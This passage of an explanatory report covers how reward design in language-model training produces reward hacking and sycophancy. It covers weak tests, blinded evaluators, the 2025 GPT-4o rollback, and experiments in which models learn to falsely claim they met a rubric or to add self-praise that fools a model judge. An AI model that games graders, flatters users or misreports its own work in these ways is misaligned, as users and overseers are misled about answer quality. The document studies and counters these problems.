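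R1's developers gave up learned rewards only for reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, the last stage of training for the full R1 model added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

In April 2026, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) called verifiable rewards "the dominant paradigm for scaling reasoning capabilities". Developers still add judgment where a check is too narrow, since an answer can, for instance, stay under a word limit without answering the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier methods that add a reward model, or a language model that checks whether the output does what the user meant. These methods use more memory and computing, and they bring back a judge that the model being trained could influence.

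### A proof that nobody had to find convincing

Proof checking is the clearest case of evaluation without persuasion. Lean, which dates to 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), lets mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day.

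The Lean community blog's announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four criteria: the formal statement has to be the right one, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement and no other, and the proof has to be valid. Programs settled the last three. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two checkers come with a formal proof that, assuming set theory, they can't accept a false proof. The final checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

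People had to check the first criterion, because no program can decide whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted a short statement in Mathlib, which isn't part of Alpöge's proof, so nothing in the proof's 17 million lines could have influenced them.

Software rarely has such a well-known statement to prove. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 entry points (test programs that feed input to a library) exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to inputs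 under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of the computer.

Such a guarantee against crashes is valuable, but an image library that turned every picture upside down could also satisfy it, because someone chose crashes as the thing to rule out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they benefit if the hard part requires experts, but the image example suggests they are right.

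### The judgment that comes before the check

So the scoring involves "zero discretion", but people still make choices in everything that leads up to it. They pick the problems, which need to be of suitable difficulty, because if all eight outputs pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. They also write the tests and the matching rule, for which they have to decide whether "120 dollars" counts as 120 and whether 0.5 counts as 1/2.

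As with a fixed rubric, these choices do less harm than discretion during scoring because the developer makes them before the model answers, but they can still lead to rewarding the wrong thing. Under a simple pass-or-fail rule, "I don't know" earns 0, just like a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so training favors guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention among the side effects, along with poorly calibrated confidence and drift from instructions. A developer can change the rule, for instance by also rewarding calibrated confidence, but must then make another judgment about what to reward.

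### What weak tests do to training

Tests that accept wrong programs are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. If a task lacks the test that would catch a wrong program, it accepts that program every time. By contrast, if a checker gave the wrong verdict at random 15% of the time, a correct program would still score 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15, so over many attempts training would favor the correct one.

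Zhang measured the effect by training copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks. Zhang rewarded one set of copies for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred different, automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and the main analyses were fixed in advance.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which the weak tests had rewarded a program that failed the larger set of tests. In 47.57% of these cases, with an uncertainty range of about 36% to 60%, the program was truly wrong and the reward was unearned. Many of the other programs failed because of quirks in the tests. For two other small models, the share of truly wrong programs was 45% and 63%.

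Rewarding wrong programs did surprisingly little damage. On tasks held out from training, the copies trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap larger than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs also didn't grow during the 400 training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Training seems to have preserved old mistakes without teaching new ones. This is roughly what one would expect from the reweighting formula, which multiplies the probabilities of correct and wrongly accepted programs by the same factor and so leaves their ratio unchanged.

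The weak judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues did much worse, since its share of wrong credits grew during training. One plausible explanation is that a judge that accepts vague text will accept it on every question, so a model can learn one habit and use it everywhere, whereas it can exploit a missing test for repeated numbers only on tasks with repeated numbers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that this kind of sharing between prompts can both suppress and amplify reward hacking.

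Zhang's result is also limited to tiny models, short tasks and brief training, and larger models do find general shortcuts. Helff and colleagues gave models puzzles that asked for a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the answer fitted the given cases. Models trained with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5 and OLMo 3, sometimes submitted answers that passed without containing any general rule, while models without that training, such as GPT-4o, did not. The models differ in many other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence about what causes the shortcuts than Zhang's experiment.

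Passing a weak test, for example by adding a useless disclaimer to satisfy a rubric, isn't strictly influence activity, but it can be harder to notice than flattery. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers, because the checker's verdict in the record is the same 1 for them as for correct answers. Developers therefore need outside information, such as a reference score or an expert's audit of some of the outputs. Zhang found that developers can decide where to look with little compute by having the untrained model write 16 solutions per task and counting how many pass the weak tests but fail stronger ones. Across tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the unearned reward that appeared later.

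The harm can spread beyond the task. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misaligned behavior on separate evaluations rose clearly in the training runs where the model learned to reward hack, but not in the others. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts, and may not have this effect. Developers appear to be making progress on deliberate cheating. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

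### Tasks that no program can check

Most requests to a chatbot have no stored answer to compare the response with. Training on checkable tasks might still improve these responses if a model that learns to solve mathematics problems correctly also becomes more careful, or less sycophantic, on other tasks.

For general quality, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found little such benefit. The researchers trained models with either a checker or a reward model on various kinds of prompts, then measured open-ended answers on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares them with another model's answers. (The checker for general web questions was itself a model that compared answers.)

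| Training prompts | With a checker | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Questions from the web | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended chat | – | 61.2 |

Training with a checker on 46 times as many web questions didn't help. Transfer in the other direction worked well, and training with a reward model on chat prompts did nearly as well on mathematics and code as training with the checker. But the benchmark relies on a model judge, and a reward model may partly teach a model to please judges, so some of the 61.2 score could come from pleasing the judge, which a checker is supposed to prevent.

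Direct evidence on sycophancy is scarce. The best comes from models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Two of them, OLMo 3 (seven billion parameters) and Tülu 3 (eight billion), went through a stage with verifiable rewards. The table shows their sycophancy scores just before and after that stage.

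| What counts as sycophantic | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Five of the six changes are small, and none is a clear improvement. The largest change was in OLMo 3, which sided with users' opinions 11.7 points more often on questions about politics, philosophy and AI research, whose answers no program could check. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the verifiable rewards or another part of the stage caused this rise, because they compared finished checkpoints and didn't rerun the stage with different rewards or prompts. Tülu 3's rate barely changed after the same kind of stage, although it started at 92% and had less room to rise.

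Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also studied OLMo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer, then had the user insist that its answer was wrong. The model gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it, and the rate stayed about the same through the stage with verifiable rewards.

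A third study also suggests that a model's habits can survive later training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of checkpoints and found that in most of them the tendency to yield to users was there before any of these later stages. They also tested how well the original base model predicted which questions a later model yields on. After allowing for how the models answered without pressure, it predicted at most 15% of that pattern in models that went through imitation and preference training, and 33–94% in five versions of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning alone.

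This is what one would expect if training with a checker changes only behavior that affects whether an answer passes. When a mathematics problem includes no user opinion, training on it rewards neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the user. A developer could add a wrong answer suggested by the user, so that agreeing scores 0. Training on such problems should make the model less likely to accept wrong answers in mathematics. None of these studies tested whether it would also make the model less likely to agree with users about politics.

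## Hiding the user's opinions and framing from the evaluator

Raters and reward models usually see the user's opinion, because it is part of the prompt, and it can change which output they score higher. A checker that only compares a number with a stored answer doesn't have this problem. Developers can blind the evaluator to the opinion, so that it judges an answer without seeing what the user hoped to hear. They can also hide the opinion from the model that writes the answer, or train the evaluator to give it no weight.

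### How much the user's views affect scores

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them leaned toward the user's views. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%.

The researchers then looked for a cause in human ratings. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of outputs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user, and used the comparisons to predict which output the rater had preferred. No single feature changed an output's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an output more likely to be preferred.

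Training can magnify a difference as small as six points. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 0.24 between two scores. With $\beta = 5$, the reweighting formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that training on this gap multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer over the other one by 3.3.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

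These workers did not hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to want them confirmed. They also had no internet access, and some of the wrong answers were convincing. Blinding can't stop a convincing wrong answer from misleading evaluators, because it hides only the user's opinions and framing, and they still see the answer.

Newer reward models still have the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by adding a user's suggestion to questions that each model could answer correctly without one.

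| Reward model | Backs the user's wrong answer | Backs the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

Each reward model was tested only on questions it got right without a suggestion, so hiding the suggestion would remove these errors. But a correct suggestion might have helped on the questions the model got wrong by itself, which the test leaves out. The DeBERTa model agrees with the user about 60% of the time whether the user is right or wrong, so the extra sentence seems to make its judgments less reliable as well as biasing them.

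Some of the preference for agreement in human ratings is justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted how often the preferred output was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In the first two datasets, the margin was about 14 points when the user had made a correct factual claim, which an answer should agree with.

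Ratings are also only one source of sycophancy. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues traced, preference training raised sycophancy in just four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models' sycophancy scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Making the evaluator neutral would therefore have prevented only a small increase. To reduce the existing sycophancy, the evaluator has to score agreeing with a user's mistake clearly lower than correcting it.

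### Where to remove the opinion

Suppose a user writes: "What is the capital of Australia? I think the answer is Sydney." Developers can intervene in three places:

- With a blinded evaluator, the model reads the whole message, but the evaluator sees only the question and the answer.
- With neutral rewriting, the model receives only "What is the capital of Australia?" and can't adapt its answer to the user's opinion.
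- With an equal-score rule, the evaluator reads everything but has to give an answer the same score whatever the user thinks.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call the equal-score rule counterfactual invariance. For this example it can be written as

$r(q, o, a) = r(q, o', a)$

where $r$ is the score, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, and $o$ and $o'$ any two opinions, including no opinion at all. A reward model might break the rule like this:

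| Answer | Score without the opinion | Score with "I think the answer is Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Sydney | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The user's opinion lowers the correct answer's score by 0.8 points and raises the wrong answer's by 1.1. This reduces the predicted chance that a rater prefers "Canberra" from 82% to 40%. The equation requires each row to contain the same number twice but doesn't determine which number, so an evaluator that always preferred "Sydney" would also satisfy it.

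The equation is also stricter than training requires. If the opinion lowered both answers' scores by 0.8, "Canberra" would still lead by 1.5 points, and training would have the same effect. Developers who test a reward model should therefore check whether the opinion changes the gap between the answers' scores.

The interventions affect training differently. Suppose the model initially tells this user "Sydney" 40% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. The reweighting formula gives these results:

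| Training setup | "Sydney" answers to this user afterwards |
|---|---|
| Evaluator sees the opinion | 50% |
| Evaluator sees it, but agreeing costs 0.4 points | 40% |
| Blinded evaluator, or equal scores of 2.0 and 0.5 | 13% |
| Model trains only on the neutral question | About 40%, unless what it learns carries over |

When the user's opinion is hidden only from the evaluator, the model learns to resist it, because the model still reads the opinion, sometimes agrees with it, and gets a lower score for doing so. If developers instead rewrite users' messages in neutral terms before the model sees them in training, the model can't learn this, and they have to keep rewriting messages after release.

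The penalty in the second row follows a method from Shapira and colleagues, who derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. This penalty leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before this training, which is a serious limitation if most sycophancy comes from earlier stages.

If the equal-score rule held perfectly, it would have the same effect as blinding. In practice, blinding requires developers to remove the opinion from every prompt, whereas they can teach the rule with a limited set of examples. Blinding can also fail to hide the opinion, because an answer that begins "You're right, it's Sydney" reveals it to an evaluator who never saw the user's message.

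### What the experiments found

Direct tests of blinded evaluators are scarce. Sharma and colleagues tried a weaker version, in which they began the conversation given to the reward model with a request to ignore the user's mistakes. Picking the highest-scoring of many outputs then gave somewhat more truthful answers than it did without the request. With or without the request, the reward model did much worse than an evaluator that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the output picked from 4,096 was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with the truth-preferring evaluator.

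Comparing a model's answers to a question with and without the user's opinion indicates what a perfect neutral rewrite could achieve. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether it is wrong not to tip when picking up food. Across three neutral wordings, the model answered no in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added "I think the author is in the wrong", it answered yes in 4 of 5. The researchers chose this case to illustrate sycophancy, so it isn't evidence of how often rewriting would help.

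*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the effect. The researchers recorded a small model's internal activity while it read a neutral question, then put this activity in place of the model's own while it read the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the substitution. Some of the remaining errors were ordinary factual mistakes.

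The user's opinion may also appear outside the latest message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. A program that rewrites only the question would leave the profile in place.

Consistency training teaches the model to behave as if the prompt did not contain the user's opinion. Irpan and colleagues had each model answer neutral questions, then added a user's preference for a wrong answer to each question and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. In a second version, they trained the model to keep its internal activity close to what it had been on the neutral question. The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion, with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in parentheses.

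| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

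The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points with little loss of knowledge. Gemini, the strongest model, had less room to improve and gained at most 3 points. Training gave the smallest model roughly 35–40% of the gain from substituting the internal activity directly.

When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU score fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. But training a model on its own answers reinforces its mistakes. If it answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, consistency training will make it give that answer to every user. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much of a prompt, and say that their tests for this were not exhaustive.

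The evidence for the equal-score rule is weaker. Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred output 80% of the time and the rejected one 20%. They penalized the reward model when its scores differed systematically between groups of outputs that should have differed only in an irrelevant feature. After training with an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of test prompts produced the phrase in all 50 sampled outputs. With the penalty, that share fell to 62.64%, or to 19.78% when the researchers applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected outputs.

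In these prompts, however, the user's guess was always correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can stop the model from saying this habitually, but doesn't test whether the model stops agreeing with mistakes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty enforces only a necessary condition for the equation. Two groups of outputs can have the same distribution of scores even if the opinion changes every output's score.

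Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward agreement from reward models that had already been trained. They looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement with the user, and deleted it. The same method reduced biases involving length, hedging and the position of an answer, but it couldn't reduce support for users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less support for correct ones. Reward models apparently use some of the same internal signals to score good answers and answers that agree with the user.

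Developers may do better by changing the training examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used artificial examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion of it. This worked best when the researchers left out claims the model couldn't already classify as true or false, presumably because a model can't learn to put the correct answer ahead of the user's opinion if it can't identify that answer.

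### When the opinion is part of the task

To decide whether to hide a user's opinion from the evaluator, a developer can ask whether a well-informed answer would change if the user held the opposite view. The capital of Australia is the same whatever the user believes, so the user's opinion about it is a source of bias. But if a user planning a holiday says they hate flying, a good answer should recommend trains, and an evaluator who can't see the remark may mark that answer down. Many messages fall between these cases, and the user's view should change only part of the answer.

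| What the user adds | What should stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather take the train" | Prices and travel times | The recommendation |
| "I'm a pharmacist" | Whether two drugs are safe together | Vocabulary and detail |
| "I feel like a complete failure" | The facts and any warnings | Tone, and what comes first |
| "I wrote this poem" | The main strengths and faults | Suggestions for revision |

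Claims of expertise are difficult because they are some evidence of who is right, but anyone can make them. If a self-described pharmacist thinks ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, the answer can use technical language but still has to warn about bleeding. If the user says their doctor has approved the combination, the evaluator needs that fact about the case to judge the advice. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes users in its prompts as anything from beginners to experienced practitioners. Developers can use similar prompts to check whether a claimed qualification changes a score that should stay the same.

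When a user is in distress, a blinded evaluator may reward a brisk list of options because it can't see why kindness matters. Some measures of sycophancy could encourage the same mistake. One of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation as sycophantic, although it also scores human replies for comparison. A good answer can acknowledge that someone feels like a failure without agreeing that they are one.

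Requests for feedback are better suited to blinding. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The comments were more positive when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative when they said they disliked it. The text was the same in each case, so an evaluator can judge whether the criticism is accurate without knowing who wrote the text.

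These cases suggest using two scores. A blinded evaluator can judge whether the facts and criticisms are right, while another evaluator reads the whole conversation and judges whether the answer suits the user. The second evaluator may reward flattery, so its score should carry limited weight and should not offset a factual error.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, also split the reward, scoring five things separately, including factual correctness and whether the model keeps its position under pressure. They distinguish resisting pressure from responding to evidence. A user who insists "I'm sure it's Sydney" has given no evidence, but one who points out an arithmetic error has given the model a reason to change its answer. In tests on five models, training with the split reward reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points, even though the training contained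 no pressure of that form. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons.

Developers still have to decide which reactions are appropriate, and experts don't agree on this. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes a survey in which experts considered sycophancy a significant problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviors count as sycophancy.

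### When the user is the rater

Blinding can't work when users rate answers themselves, such as by clicking thumbs-up, because they already know what they believe and what they hoped to hear.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

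OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as similar to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the second account, OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

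A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores correction 1 point higher than agreement, while the reward from users' clicks scores agreement 2 points higher than correction. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and clicks have a weight of 0.2, correction leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.2, although neither reward has changed.

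OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the clicks. The company also suspects that the memory changes and fresher data contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage the clicks caused.

The user trial before release was a poor check on the reward because it had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but users who enjoy agreement when they click thumbs-up will probably enjoy it in a trial too. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions more, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since said that it will block releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

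Ratings from other sources fit this explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied conversations in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the margin in favor of the more agreeable output was 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers played the user, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their prompts, outputs and instructions, so whether the rater is the user may explain only some of the gap.

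Developers can still use the clicks without training on them directly. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is a good reason to examine a conversation. Someone other than the user can then score the answer without seeing the user's opinion. But users who are happy with a wrong answer won't click thumbs-down, so developers also need to review a random sample of the other conversations.

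## Hiding the model's claims about its own answer

Hiding the user's opinion still leaves the evaluator reading whatever the model writes about its own answer. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 3 March to 17 April. The model could add any of these sentences to its answer:

- Praise: "This is a clear and thorough explanation."
- A claim of completion: "I have checked every step and covered everything you asked for."
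- A stated confidence: "I'm about 80% sure that the answer is 45."

The user doesn't need the model's praise of its own explanation, because reading the explanation shows whether it is clear. When the work is on the page, the user also doesn't need the claim that it is complete, because they can see whether any steps are missing, and the claim reads the same either way. But the model's stated confidence can be useful, because the user can't tell from the number 45 how likely it is to be right. They may check a calendar before booking a flight if they read "80%", but not bother if they read "99%".

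Claims about work that the user can't see are an exception. If a model has edited a company's software, the user needs to know "I ran the tests and two failed", provided it is true.

The model can write these sentences with almost no effort, so an evaluator should give praise and claims of completion no weight, as in the extension of Powell's model. The model can express confidence just as easily, but developers can check that confidence against whether the answer was right.

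### Full marks for a missing derivation

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models on science questions with rubrics, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge. Before this training, they prepared the models in one of two ways. Some imitated complete answers from a larger model, which had the rubric and an instruction to maximize its score. Others wrote their own answers and learned, word by word, to match the probabilities the larger model would have given to each possible next word.

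After the model had trained on the rubric score for 600 steps, the researchers searched its answers for phrases claiming that the answer was correct or met the rubric. The same judge then regraded the answers containing such phrases, with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone.

| How the model was prepared | Answers with such claims | Average score before regrading | Average score after |
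|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching probabilities on its own answers | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The other answers kept their original scores, so in the first row the regraded answers lost about 0.57 on average. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model that had imitated complete answers described the derivation as if it had already given one, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. The other model wrote out formulas and got 0.648.

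False claims also hide the difference between better and worse answers. By step 600, the judge was giving full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of the groups from the model that had imitated complete answers, so the model could learn nothing from the rubric score in those groups.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the small model copied and the judge then rewarded. In another run, they dropped the instruction to maximize the score, and the model learned a different shortcut. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, the model wrote an outline telling the reader to provide a quantitative example, but didn't give one. The judge awarded it 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a rule for spotting outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Deleting self-praise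 would not have helped, because an outline doesn't have to contain any.

The fall to 0.404 comes from a late stage of one run and shouldn't be taken as typical. In the paper's main comparison, a different judge that also required evidence scored two models trained with the same recipe at 0.682 and 0.815 on new science questions.

### When training discovers that self-praise pays

An unmodified judge has many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately added a known weakness. One judge used a rubric to score each answer from 0 to 1. A second judge checked the answer for self-praise and added 0.5 if it found any. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on the total but recorded the two parts separately.

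They counted the bonus as discovered once it had clearly raised the total and self-praise had become common among the highest-scoring answers. This happened at step 478 in training on instruction following and at step 460 on medical questions. A bonus for a polite, reassuring tone took only 68 steps to discover on the medical questions.

The delay occurred because, early in training, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Training on the rubric score therefore did little to reinforce it, while features that often appeared in good answers spread along with them. Inability doesn't explain the delay, since the model praised itself in 95% of attempts when asked.

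The bonus did a lot of damage once it was discovered. The table gives each model's score on a benchmark for the skill it was trained on. IFBench tests instruction following.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Rubric score plus the bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Both models trained with the bonus ended up worse than before training. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a model judge, only partly showed this. The model trained on instruction following scored higher there with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5), while the medical model scored lower with the bonus.

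A bonus worth half the rubric's range is probably larger and more reliable than most natural weaknesses. But a smaller bonus may only delay the problem. When Wang, Hao and colleagues cut a bonus for a stock closing phrase from 0.5 to 0.3, the model discovered it at step 133 instead of step 91.

The problem began at step 478 in the first run and step 460 in the second, so a developer who found little self-praise at step 400 would have been reassured too soon. The researchers also built a program in which a language model compares answers from different stages of training, without access to the separate scores. It put the start at steps 482 and 454, and cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that examined each stage separately put the start at step 332 in the first run and missed the problem in the second.

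### Four ways to stop rewarding the claims

The warfarin rubric gives 0.7 points for listing signs of bleeding that need urgent care. If a model writes, "I've included all the warning signs to watch for," but lists none, a lenient judge may award the points anyway.

Developers can delete a model's claims about its own work before the judge reads the answer. This is easy when a claim always has the same form, such as a last line giving a confidence score. Otherwise, a filter has to separate these claims from the rest of the answer, and some sentences contain both. If the filter deletes "As I've explained, both drugs raise the risk of bleeding", it may remove the only mention of the risk.

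Telling the judge to ignore such claims requires no filter. The regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues suggests this can work well even with the judge that was fooled before. But their new prompt also required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met, so we can't attribute the drop from 0.830 to the instruction alone. The regraded answers also came from a model trained against the old prompt. Training against the new one would give the model many chances to find wording that the instruction doesn't cover.

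Requiring quotations makes the judge's verdicts easier to check. In the regrading, the researchers removed credit if the quoted text was missing from the answer, was only a heading, or asked for content without supplying it. This lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404, perhaps because having to find a quotation had already made the judge stricter. Quotations don't help with every criterion, since no single passage proves that an answer is concise or free of errors. They also show only that the answer contains a statement, and that statement may be false.

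With any of these three methods, the model should get no reward for an empty claim, but it also gets no penalty. A model that already praises its answers may therefore keep doing so, just as a model trained with a checker may keep flattering users.

A rule that penalizes a model's claims about its own answer can train it to leave them out. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two such rules, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI included in the rubrics for its model's general training. The model must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, and it must not explain why its answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. The second rule still allows it to describe what the answer contains.

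The report also acknowledges that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty, because the rules prohibit hedges such as "I might be wrong" and other criteria reward a single, decisive answer. The penalty is meant to remove self-praise, but it can also remove a warning the user needs about the answer.

A narrower rule could penalize statements that the answer is good or complete, but allow those that identify a doubtful fact. A user who reads "I'm not sure about the maximum dose" knows what to check. Ending every answer with "This may not be accurate" is as uninformative as ending every answer with praise, because neither depends on how accurate the answer is.

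### Why evaluators reward assertive wording

Allowing models to express doubt isn't enough if evaluators mark it down. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

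| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

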